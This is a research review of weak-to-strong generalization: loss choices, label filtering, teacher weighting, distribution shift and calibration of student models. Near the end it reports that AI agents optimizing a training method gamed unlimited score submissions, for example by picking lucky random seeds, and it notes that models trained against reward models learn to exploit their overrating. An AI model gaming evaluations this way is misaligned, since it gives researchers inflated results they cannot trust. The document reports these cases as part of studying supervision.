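Xu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for confident students. Their bound on the student's cross-entropy error includes the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and they conclude that lower entropy helps the student beat its teacher. But the entropy term cancels against part of another term in the bound, leaving the KL divergence from student to teacher and a residual, which confidence also affects. Confidence that exceeds accuracy also raises the cross-entropy error itself. A student that is right 84% of the time has a cross-entropy of 0.44 if its confidence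 is always 0.84, and 0.75 if its confidence is always 0.99.

### Forward and reverse losses

Ordinary training minimises the forward divergence, from teacher to student. Yao and colleagues propose minimising the reverse divergence in their companion paper, partly because of the guaranteed gain described earlier. They also argue that a forward loss makes the student match all of the teacher's probabilities, including unreliable ones, whereas a reverse loss lets it concentrate on the teacher's confident predictions.

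They test both KL divergence and cross-entropy in each direction. In the forward direction the two give the same student, but in the reverse direction they do not:

- forward cross-entropy = −(sum over classes of teacher's probability × ln student's probability)
- reverse cross-entropy = −(sum over classes of student's probability × ln teacher's probability)

Reverse cross-entropy equals reverse KL plus the entropy of the student's predictions, so minimising it also pushes the student to be more confident. As an example, the table gives each loss for a doubtful weak label, where the teacher's probability for "yes" is 0.6.

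| Student's probability for "yes" | Forward cross-entropy | Reverse KL | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

When the weak teacher's label is 0.6, forward cross-entropy and reverse KL are both lowest if the student also predicts 0.6. Reverse cross-entropy keeps falling as the student becomes more certain, so it pushes the student towards 1 whether the label is 0.6 or 0.95, though more strongly at 0.95.

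The losses also lead to different confidence when labels conflict. In the earlier example of ten equivalent film reviews, the teacher labelled eight correctly and two wrongly, each time with confidence 0.9. A student that gives all ten the same prediction is right on all of them under any of these losses. Its confidence settles at 0.74 with a forward loss and 0.79 with reverse KL. With reverse cross-entropy it moves towards 1, which is justified here because every prediction is correct. If the teacher had labelled six of the ten wrongly, the student would be wrong on all ten, with confidence 0.58 under a forward loss and close to 1 under reverse cross-entropy.

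Reverse losses also make a confident student less likely to change its answer. Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, but a wrong label gives that answer only 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's score is 0.85 for forward cross-entropy, 0.24 for reverse KL and 0.10 for reverse cross-entropy. Under the reverse losses, labels that contradict a confident answer therefore have little effect, much as under the confidence loss, whether that answer is right or wrong.

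### Results with reverse losses

Yao and colleagues compared the losses on the harmlessness data used in the Pythia and GPT-2 experiments and on a second preference dataset, about helpfulness. Each family has six pairs of models, so there are 12 settings across the two datasets, and they ran each setting three times. With GPT-2, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 settings, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat standard cross-entropy in 10. The student trained with a reverse loss at least matched its teacher in 10 of the 12 settings. They report similar trends for Pythia.

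They also report a small advantage for larger models from the Qwen2.5 family on the harmlessness data.

| Teacher and student | Forward cross-entropy | Forward KL | Reverse cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion and 7 billion | 95.00% | 95.07% | 95.36% | 95.28% |
| 3 billion and 14 billion | 95.90% | 95.70% | 96.10% | 95.80% |
| 7 billion and 14 billion | 96.12% | 96.44% | 96.82% | 96.51% |

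The two forward losses should produce the same student, so any difference between their columns is training noise, which reaches 0.32 points even after averaging three runs. The reverse losses beat their forward counterparts by 0.07 to 0.70 points, and only the largest of these six differences is clearly bigger than the noise. The GPT-2 results are better evidence, at least for reverse KL, which beat forward KL in every setting.

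The benefit was much larger when Yao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the weak labels by swapping the probabilities of the two replies in some examples. The figures below are for GPT-2 Medium with GPT-2 Base as its teacher.

| Labels swapped | Forward cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| 20% | 86.2% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| 30% | 81.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
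| 40% | 72.8% | 81.8% | 80.6% |

This is the expected result if a reverse loss reduces the influence of labels that contradict a student's confident predictions. The reverse losses helped GPT-2 Large less. With GPT-2 Base as its teacher and 30% of labels swapped, it scored 91.3% with forward cross-entropy and about 92% with either reverse loss. Swapping half of the labels leaves nothing to learn, and accuracies ranged from 27% to 60% without a clear pattern. Each result comes from a single run. The swaps are also random, and students correct random mistakes most easily, so these results are not good evidence that reverse losses help against a teacher's systematic mistakes.

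A more specific reason to use reverse cross-entropy, given by Xu and colleagues, is that it is less sensitive to the teacher's uncertainty. Suppose we shrink every weak label towards 0.5, so that 0.9 becomes 0.54. With standard cross-entropy, the student's best prediction also shrinks to 0.54, and training stops pushing the student towards the right answer once it reaches that value. With reverse cross-entropy, the best prediction stays at 1. In their experiments, students trained with the reverse loss remained accurate even when the labels were almost exactly 0.5, while the accuracy of the others dropped rapidly.

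This robustness is a disadvantage for calibration. A student that learns the same thing from a label of 0.54 as from one of 0.9 loses the teacher's information about which questions are doubtful, so it cannot learn the teacher's calibration.

In practice, reverse cross-entropy alone is not always better. Xu and colleagues compared it with the confidence loss and two combinations of reverse and standard cross-entropy, using older Qwen models and the same two kinds of preference data. Their own combination uses the reverse loss for labels below a chosen level of confidence and standard cross-entropy for the rest. The other, taken from earlier work on noisy labels, is a weighted sum of both losses on every example.

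| Data, teacher and student | Standard | Reverse | Confidence loss | Switch by confidence | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 1.8 and 7 billion | 96.45% | 95.93% | 96.40% | 96.75% | 96.50% |
| Harmlessness, 1.8 and 14 billion | 96.03% | 94.93% | 95.65% | 96.08% | 95.70% |
| Harmlessness, 7 and 14 billion | 96.48% | 95.75% | 96.13% | 96.58% | 96.13% |
| Helpfulness, 1.8 and 7 billion | 68.45% | 69.08% | 68.80% | 69.20% | 69.25% |
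| Helpfulness, 1.8 and 14 billion | 66.03% | 67.45% | 67.73% | 69.20% | 68.65% |
| Helpfulness, 7 and 14 billion | 67.90% | 69.13% | 69.20% | 69.78% | 70.85% |

For all three pairs, the reverse loss was worse than the standard loss on harmlessness and better on helpfulness. The harmlessness result is the opposite of what Yao and colleagues found with Qwen2.5 on the same dataset. The two tasks may give different results because harmlessness is easier. Models answer about 96% of the harmlessness questions correctly, so most labels there are probably confident and standard cross-entropy already gives a clear signal. On helpfulness the teacher's labels are often uncertain, and the reverse loss makes better use of them.

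The combinations improved on standard cross-entropy by up to 3 points on helpfulness but at most 0.3 on harmlessness. They add settings to choose, and the table has no error bars, so only the helpfulness gains deserve much weight.

Those gains probably come with worse calibration. On helpfulness, even the best student is wrong on about 29% of questions. The reverse part of the loss pushes the student towards certainty on the questions where its teacher was least sure, and the student is probably wrong on more than 29% of those. If its confidence on them reached 0.95, it would be overconfident by at least 20 points.

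### Keeping only some of the weak labels

A simpler idea is to discard labels that are likely to be wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. On both language tasks and chess, this helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate but stopped being useful at around 70% to 80%. When most labels are right, this filter discards many correct ones, and the confident labels it keeps tend to be on easy questions. EleutherAI instead removed the 10% of labels that disagreed most with a simple classifier trained on the student's own activations, and this did worse than keeping every label.

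Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, had much more success with a filter that uses the teacher's internal activations instead of its stated confidence. They train a small network to predict from these activations whether the teacher's answer is correct. The network learns from a dataset with true labels, such as a broad collection of exam questions, then scores the teacher's answers on other datasets of the same format. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers. The table compares this with training on a random sample of weak labels and with training on a random sample of true labels, each the same size as the filtered set. The knowledge scores are averages over five multiple-choice datasets.

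| Task, teacher and student | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Filtered weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B and 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

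Uzunoğlu and colleagues report how much of the improvement from true labels the student recovers, starting from its own score before training. In the first row, the filter raises this recovery from 12% to 96%. PGR starts from the teacher's score instead, and for the same student it rises from 0.83 to 0.99. The untrained student is already far ahead of its teacher, so PGR looks high for any method here, and the recovery figure better shows what the filter adds.

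Selecting by the teacher's own confidence raised the first student's accuracy only from 74.7% to 75.1%, which agrees with what Burns and colleagues found. The teacher's activations evidently contain information about its mistakes that its stated confidence does not.

In the last row, the filtered labels did better than true ones because the filter had picked puzzles that were better to learn from. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official best moves, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves, about 95% of which were correct anyway. The fairest ceiling for this student is therefore 43.6%, not 39.9%. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but a random selection of equal difficulty gave only 35.9%, so easiness alone doesn't explain the benefit.

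The filter needs true labels from a closely related task, and it worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It is also likely to make students overconfident. On the knowledge tasks, about 98% of the labels the filter kept were correct. A student that learned to be about 98% confident from these labels, and stayed that confident on the test questions, would be overconfident by about 11 points at 87% accuracy. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report calibration errors between 0.02 and 0.14, but these are for the filter's scores, not for the student.

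### Choosing between several teachers

Filtering selects labels by whether they are correct. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) argues that correctness is the wrong standard for choosing between teachers, because a student inherits only the errors it can represent. For example, a teacher with a squared error of 6 would produce a better student than one with a squared error of 4 if the student inherited 1 of the 6 but 3 of the 4. Li and Cai prove that weighting teachers by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured by how far the student's error exceeds the minimum its representation allows.

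Predictions alone are not enough to tell which errors the student will inherit. Li and Cai construct two situations that differ only in the correct answers; the teachers' predictions are the same in both, and so are the students'.

| Situation | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| B | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training the student does harm in the first situation and good in the second, and the two can't be distinguished using unlabelled data alone, however much there is. Some true labels are therefore needed, but only a modest number, because the only unknowns are the teachers' weights. The extra error from choosing these weights badly is roughly proportional to (number of teachers − 1) / (number of true labels), regardless of the student's size.

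These results hold for squared error and for students that are linear in their labels, such as a linear layer on a frozen model. The experiments use only synthetic data. Li and Cai do not establish how often a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its value in practice. Choosing a teacher by accuracy still makes sense when one is much better than the others, as in the comparisons between small and large teachers described earlier. The argument matters more when several teachers are about equally accurate but make different mistakes.

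### Intermediate models and extra pretraining

In chess, students learned well from slightly weaker teachers and badly from much weaker ones. Burns and colleagues therefore replaced one large step with three small ones. The smallest model taught a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, up to the final student. Each step used 50,000 new puzzles. With direct training, accuracy levelled off as the gap grew, but with intermediate models it kept rising. The same approach brought only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling. There was less reason to avoid a large step on those tasks, because PGR did not fall as the gap grew.

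Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the chess experiment, with and without their filter, on open models, going from Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters to 14 billion.

| Training of the 14-billion-parameter student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Directly from the smallest model, no filter | 38.1% |
| Through intermediate models, no filter | 39.1% |
| Directly from the smallest model, filtered | 44.1% |
| Directly from the 8-billion-parameter model, filtered | 46.1% |
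| Through intermediate models, filtered | 48.2% |

The intermediate models added only one point without the filter but four with it, probably because each model passed fewer of its mistakes on to the next.

The effect of a chain on calibration should depend on the type of label. With soft labels, a student that is calibrated to its labels cannot be more confident than its teacher on average, so mean confidence cannot rise along the chain even though accuracy does. If accuracy rose from 60% to 80% and the first teacher had a mean confidence of 60%, the last student would have an ECE of at least 0.20. Chess uses hard labels, so a student's confidence follows how often it agrees with its immediate teacher. Overconfidence is the greater risk in this case, because neighbouring models in a chain are likely to agree often, including on wrong moves.

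For reward modelling, the best method Burns and colleagues found was to continue pretraining the student on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, before training it on the weak labels. Stopping training at the best point according to true labels gave a further benefit, and the two together made results on reward modelling competitive with those on the other tasks. Only the extra pretraining is usable in practice, because choosing the stopping point this way requires true labels. The extra pretraining changes what the student knows rather than which targets it has to match, so there is no obvious reason for it to make the student overconfident. If it raises accuracy and leaves confidence unchanged, it could make an underconfident student's calibration worse.

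### Rescaling the student's confidence

Since many of these methods change confidence as a side effect, it would be convenient to correct it afterwards. Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling for this in 2017. It is the method that Kim and colleagues applied to teachers, used here on the finished student. For two classes, with z as the difference between the student's two scores and T as the number that divides them,

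P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Dividing the logit z by a temperature T moves every probability towards 0.5 if T is above 1 and away from 0.5 if T is below 1. Because T is positive, dividing by it never changes the sign of z, so each probability stays on the same side of 0.5 and accuracy doesn't change. With more than two classes, accuracy is also unchanged because the highest score is still the highest after division.

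If the student from the earlier calculation, which is right on 67.5% of questions, always has a confidence of 0.60, its score difference is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. A confidence of 0.675 requires a difference of ln(0.675/0.325) = 0.73, so the right value of T is 0.41/0.73, or about 0.55.

This calculation uses the student's true accuracy. In practice, one chooses T to minimise cross-entropy on held-out examples with true labels. Weak labels cannot replace the true labels, because fitting T to them would match the student's confidence to its agreement with the teacher. In this example, the weak labels give the student's answers an average probability of at most 0.60, so the fitted T would be at least 1 and the student would stay underconfident.

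A few hundred true labels can be enough to fit T, since it is a single number. With 400 labels, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 2.3 points, well below the 7.5-point error in the example. But those labels must come from questions like those the student will answer. If true answers exist only for easy questions, the fitted T may be wrong for hard ones.

A single T also cannot correct every distortion. Under the confidence loss with α = 0.75, weak labels of 0.5 and 0.9 for the student's answer become targets of 0.875 and 0.975. Suppose the student's confidence should match the weak labels. A T of 1.67 brings the second target back to 0.9 but lowers the first only to 0.76, still far above the correct 0.5.

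## Do these patterns hold for larger models, other tasks and human teachers?

Nearly all the direct evidence on student calibration comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters that choose between two replies. A system too capable for people to check would be far larger, write its own answers and learn from human judgements. For the accuracy results to hold for such a system, the student must still know more about the task from pretraining than its teacher, and the teacher's mistakes must still be hard for the student to reproduce. The calibration results also depend on how well calibrated the labels are, and on a definition of confidence that suits the task.

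### Imitating people

Burns and colleagues describe two differences that could make their results too optimistic, one of which they call imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because developers train them on human text. If such a model learns from human labels, the easiest way to fit the labels may be to predict what the human rater would say, including the rater's mistakes.

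Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but this trend could reverse with human teachers, because larger language models are better at predicting people. GPT-4 had no comparable training in imitating small classifiers. In the earlier calculation with priors, a student needed many labels before it came to imitate its teacher, because the teacher's mistakes took a long description. Pretraining on human text may already supply most of that description for a human teacher. When Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by putting the weak label in the prompt, the student lost almost all of its gain over the teacher, though no real task would make imitation quite that easy.

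Imitation would also affect calibration. If 95% of raters make the same mistake on a question, a student that predicts raters perfectly gives that wrong answer with confidence 0.95, even though it is perfectly calibrated to the raters.

### Knowledge that pretraining never spelled out

The other difference is pretraining leakage. GPT-4's pretraining text almost certainly contains simple science questions and answers like those in the test sets. Weak labels then only have to draw out an ability that people already demonstrate in that text. Nobody has written down superhuman answers, so a future model's best knowledge may be latent and harder to draw out.

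Burns and colleagues tested this with images. Their teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet. The students were linear classifiers on top of frozen DINO models, which had been trained on images without labels. They used another 10,000 photographs as the test set.

| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
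| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students clearly beat their teacher, although neither had seen a class label in pretraining. The better student gained more but had the lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* repeated the test with AlexNet and DINO ViT-B/8. The teacher scored 54.9% and the student 66.8%, against a ceiling of 74.5%, for a PGR of 0.61. Since the models were the same, details of the training must matter a good deal.

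The experiment shows that weak labels can draw out knowledge that did not appear as answers in pretraining. It is less informative about superhuman knowledge, because people easily recognise the categories. DINO was also pretrained on ImageNet's own training photographs, so its features suit the task unusually well. Some relevant pretraining also seems necessary. Yao, Wang and colleagues prove for a simplified model that a large network starting from random values cannot learn certain hard tasks even from true labels, so it ends up worse than any reasonable teacher.

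### Data that the teacher does not know

In most experiments, the teacher labels the same kind of data it was trained on. A human supervisor may have to judge unfamiliar cases, as a radiologist does when reading scans from a new machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* simulates this by training and testing the student on data from a source the teacher has not seen.

In one test, the teacher, AlexNet, was trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It then labelled versions damaged in 19 ways for the student, DINO ViT-B/8. The student was less accurate than its teacher on 11 of the 19 types of damage. Three further tests used the same two models on photographs of wild animals from new camera locations, tissue samples from new hospitals and satellite images from other years.

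| Data | Teacher | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The students recovered almost none of a very large gap. This may be partly because these tasks are harder for AlexNet than ImageNet is. The damaged photographs have the same classes as the originals, so they are clearer evidence that unfamiliarity itself does harm.

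The language results include much larger models, and they show that a large student cannot make up for labels that contain almost no information. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters learned from Indian medical exam questions and then labelled American ones. It was right 25.7% of the time, while guessing among the usual four options gets 25%. Meditron-70B, a medical model 140 times as large, reached only 27.6% when trained on these labels, compared with 36.4% when trained on true labels.

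Larger students gained more on product reviews by new reviewers, as they did on the language tasks of Burns and colleagues. A Qwen teacher scored 66.3%, its 7-billion-parameter student 67.7% and its 14-billion-parameter student 71.0%. The confidence loss raised accuracy from 66.8% to 68.3% on ImageNet, but it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning in four of the five language comparisons with unfamiliar data.

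Choosing between teachers helped more. Twenty teachers that differed only in their random starting values varied much more in accuracy on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. RAVEN, a method proposed in the same work, weights the teachers and adjusts those weights while training the student, beginning with examples on which all teachers agree. With three teachers, it raised average accuracy on the image tasks in the table from 46.8% to 51.5%, and it usually gave the best teacher the most weight without using any true labels.

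The student may also meet unfamiliar data only after training. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this case with reward models, using Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training the teacher and student on one dataset and testing both on the other two in its group. After plain fine-tuning on one harmlessness dataset, the Qwen student led its teacher by 1.48 points on that dataset but by only 0.52 on another.

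One student in this study had a PGR of more than 15 on its own dataset and no net gain on another. That PGR is meaningless because the teacher and the ceiling were almost equally accurate on the student's own dataset, so Le and colleagues also report the student's lead over its teacher on each dataset.

They suspect that training on weak labels replaces broadly useful features from pretraining with features specific to one dataset. Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

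loss = mismatch with the weak labels + λ × distance from the pretrained model's activations

The distance is the average squared difference between the student's activations and those of a frozen copy of the original model, and λ sets its weight. In one case the penalty raised the student's lead on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But the penalty does not guarantee a lead on unfamiliar data, even when the student leads on familiar data. A Qwen student trained with the penalty on the HelpSteer3 dataset led its teacher by 0.33 points there and by 4.69 on a second dataset, but trailed it by 2.61 on a third.

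These studies report no calibration results for the students. If a teacher's accuracy falls more than its confidence on unfamiliar data, its soft labels will be overconfident, and a student that keeps this confidence but gains little accuracy will be overconfident too. The signs found in calibration tests on familiar data may therefore not hold on unfamiliar data.

### Misleading patterns in the labels

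A spurious correlation is a pattern that helps predict the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with why the answer is right. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Only 5% of the original training pictures break this pattern, and a classifier that relies on the background fails on them.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, ask what happens when the share of such exceptions differs between the teacher's data and the student's. They calculate both models' errors for a regression task with fixed features. In the simplest case, the two models represent the background in unrelated ways and weak labels are unlimited. On a balanced test set, the errors are then proportional to

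teacher: d + M × (0.5 − a)²

student: 1 + M × (b − a)²

Here a is the share of exceptions in the teacher's data, and b is the share in the student's. The number d is larger if the teacher's representation of the background is more complicated, and M is larger if exceptions look very different from typical examples. With d = 3 and M = 50, the formulas give these errors.

| Exceptions in teacher's data | Exceptions in student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
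|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 3.5 | 1 |
| 40% | 10% | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 11 | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 11 | 9 |

The student gains most when its data have the same share of exceptions as the teacher's, even if both are unbalanced. This is surprising because balancing the data is the usual remedy for spurious correlations. A student that cannot express the teacher's dependence on the background learns the teacher's average behavior at the mix of backgrounds in its own data. That average is most accurate when this mix matches the teacher's, much as a fitted line is most accurate near the average of the data it was fitted to. In the second row, the student is worse than its teacher no matter how many weak labels it gets.

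Experiments on four image datasets agreed with the theory. When the teacher's data were unbalanced, students gained on equally unbalanced data, and the gain shrank as their data became more balanced. Adding exceptions to the student's data helped when the teacher's data were balanced. Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that puts less weight on labels to which the student assigns low probability. This improved average accuracy for 67 of 70 combinations of models and data. All the models were frozen image models with a new last layer, so a language model whose features change during fine-tuning might respond differently.

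### Written answers and reasoning

When the student has to write an answer, a weak label can be partly right, such as a worked solution with useful steps but a wrong final answer. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* therefore compares students trained on all of a teacher's solutions, only those with a correct final answer, and only those with a wrong one.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the teacher's final answers as targets for reinforcement learning. The student wrote several solutions to each math problem and got a reward for each one whose answer matched the teacher's. The test problems came from AIME, a difficult school competition, on which Qwen3-8B scored 18.9% before this training. The results below are for an unfiltered sample of weak labels.

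| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.3% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.9% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.8% |

The same student scored between 27.4% and 28.7% when trained on true labels, and it came close to that even with the weakest teacher. Using a teacher more than four times as accurate as the weakest made almost no difference, whereas in classification better teachers reliably produced better students.

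The form of the task may explain this. In a two-class problem, a wrong label always rewards the wrong answer. But a math problem has many possible wrong answers, so the student will seldom give the same one as its teacher. The reinforcement learning method used here learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem. If no attempt matches the label, all attempts get the same reward and the student learns nothing from them. Many wrong labels may therefore be harmless, though they would do more damage if teacher and student tended to make the same mistakes.

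*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning with very little data, with noisy rewards, and with rewards that the model generates for itself. Models that generalised went through a long phase in which reward and test performance rose together, while those whose reward quickly stopped rising had memorised. Llama-3.2-3B failed in all three settings until the researchers trained it beforehand on more text from the subject and on written-out reasoning. As in classification, what the student already knows largely determines what it can learn from poor supervision. A reward that levels off early could also serve as a warning of memorisation, because observing it doesn't require true labels.

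When the teacher supplies preferences, results for written replies resemble those for classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write replies that a 0.5-billion-parameter model would prefer. GPT-4o, as judge, favoured the teacher's replies in 59.8% of comparisons, the student's in 61.5% and the ceiling's in 67.0%. The PGR is 0.23, close to what researchers have found for reward models.

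A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is also a poor guide to how it performs in use. Another model trained to score highly will learn to produce replies that the reward model overrates. Burns and colleagues list this as an open problem for students with a high PGR. A reward model can also be well calibrated on ordinary replies but badly overconfident on the ones that such training produces.

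Confidence is harder to define for written answers. If a model gives each of 100 words a probability of 0.99, the whole answer has a probability of 0.37, but the average per word is 0.99. ECE could be large or small depending on which number one uses. Different wordings of the same answer also split the probability. For problems with a short final answer, one can instead sample many solutions and use the share that agree as the confidence, or prompt the model to state its confidence.

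These measures are not interchangeable, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that they can be poorly calibrated on complex tasks. On mathematics, for example, a 4-billion-parameter student taught by Qwen3-1.7B scored 19.6% after training on unfiltered labels. Choosing labels by the average probability of the teacher's words raised this to 20.7%, while choosing them by the teacher's stated confidence lowered it to 18.7%.

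### Robustness, fairness and privacy

Calibration is one of several properties that accuracy does not guarantee. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested others with Pythia models, mainly a 14-million-parameter teacher and a 410-million-parameter student. They used four measures:

- fairness, as the difference between men and women in how often the model predicts an income above $50,000
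- accuracy on text rewritten in an unfamiliar style
- accuracy on text altered to cause mistakes
- privacy, as the share of text from private emails that an attacker can extract

They trained the models in three ways: with no extra objective, with an objective for the property added to the teacher's training, and with one added to both the teacher's and the student's training. A "yes" below means the student did better than its teacher but worse than the ceiling.

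| Property | No extra objective | Teacher only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | no | no | yes |
| Unfamiliar style | yes | yes | yes |
| Altered text | yes | no | yes |
| Privacy | no | no | no |

Only robustness to unfamiliar style improved in every case. When only the teacher was trained with the extra objective, robustness rose from 72% for the teacher to 75% for the student. The fairer teacher also produced a fairer student, but the student was no fairer than its teacher.

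The last column is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the student was trained directly for the property. Comparing this student with one trained with the same objective on an ordinary teacher's labels would show how much the better teacher contributes.

Privacy did not pass from teacher to student. With no extra objective, an attacker could extract 18% of the tested text from the teacher and 45% from the student. Protecting the teacher lowered its figure to 14%, but the student's fell only to 44%. This makes sense because the student trains on different emails and can memorise them whatever its teacher does. Protecting both models lowered the student's figure to 26%. The criterion for a "yes" could not have been met, because the ceiling leaked more than the teacher.

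Pawelczyk and colleagues added a 70-million-parameter teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student to their tests, so the students were about 6 to 71 times as large as their teachers. The results for fairness and unfamiliar style held for every pair. For altered text, neither student beat the 70-million-parameter teacher when the objective was added to both the teacher's and the student's training. These failures occurred with the better teacher, not at the widest size gaps, so the study gives no sign that a larger gap prevents these properties from transferring. But the largest student is a very small model.

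### Human teachers

There is very little evidence from human teachers. None of the experiments described here trains a strong model on answers from people known to be worse at the task and then tests the model against better answers. Burns and colleagues suggested in 2023 that schoolchildren of about eight or nine could label data for the strongest models, but only as future work. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, which asks the teacher the same question several times to find unreliable answers, also leaves human labels to future work. People are subjective and differ in ways that its reliability estimates may miss.

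The preference experiments use human judgements, but usually as the true labels. A student that judged replies better than the human raters would be marked wrong whenever it disagreed with them, so these experiments cannot detect a model that surpasses people.

The closest substitute for a test with human teachers is to train a model only on problems that people find easy. If human supervisors can label only easy cases correctly, a model has to learn from those and handle the hard ones by itself. Burns and colleagues tested this by training models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, using difficulty ratings based on people's attempts to solve them. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on hard puzzles they were no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

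Results on language tasks looked more promising when the models trained only on questions that GPT-4 rated as easy. However, GPT-4's ratings matched human ratings well only for some kinds of task, such as mathematics. If the ratings are noisy, they put some hard questions among the easy ones, which makes the results look better than they are.

Human labels also raise a problem for calibration, because a person usually just chooses an answer, whereas a small model also gives a probability. One can ask several people and use the share who choose each answer as a soft label, but this measures how much they agree. If most of them share a misconception, the label will assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

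### Which patterns hold at scale

For accuracy, the evidence reaches much further than for calibration. The table shows the largest models for which each pattern has direct support.

| Pattern | Largest models tested |
|---|---|
| Students usually beat their teachers | GPT-4 family |
| Better teachers produce more accurate students | GPT-4 family |
| Larger students copy fewer mistakes | GPT-4 family |
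| Accuracy can peak and fall during training | GPT-4 family |
| Many passes push a student below its teacher | GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) |
| Larger students have a higher ECE | GPT-2 XL |
| ECE is lowest with a medium-sized teacher | GPT-2 XL |
| ECE falls with longer training | GPT-2 XL |

Burns and colleagues suggest that aligning the first models able to automate alignment research might require bridging a gap of only about four orders of magnitude in compute, which is within the range of their experiments. But their results come from one laboratory in 2023, and most later studies use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

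Improvements found on small models may not work on large ones. Wen and colleagues let nine AI agents search for better ways to train their 4-billion-parameter student. On chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the human researchers. The agents could submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times, and they exploited this in ways that included picking lucky random seeds.

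The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but here it improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Before training, the method corrects weak labels using the student's own preferences, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues think a better way of asking for them might have worked.

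The four patterns that rest on GPT-2 XL come from a single dataset, and the three about ECE could look different in current systems. Many recent experiments use post-trained chat models as teachers. If these teachers are overconfident, their students learn that overconfidence, and a gain in accuracy can bring a student's accuracy closer to its confidence. Larger students may then be better calibrated than smaller ones, which would reverse the trend in the Pythia and GPT-2 experiments.
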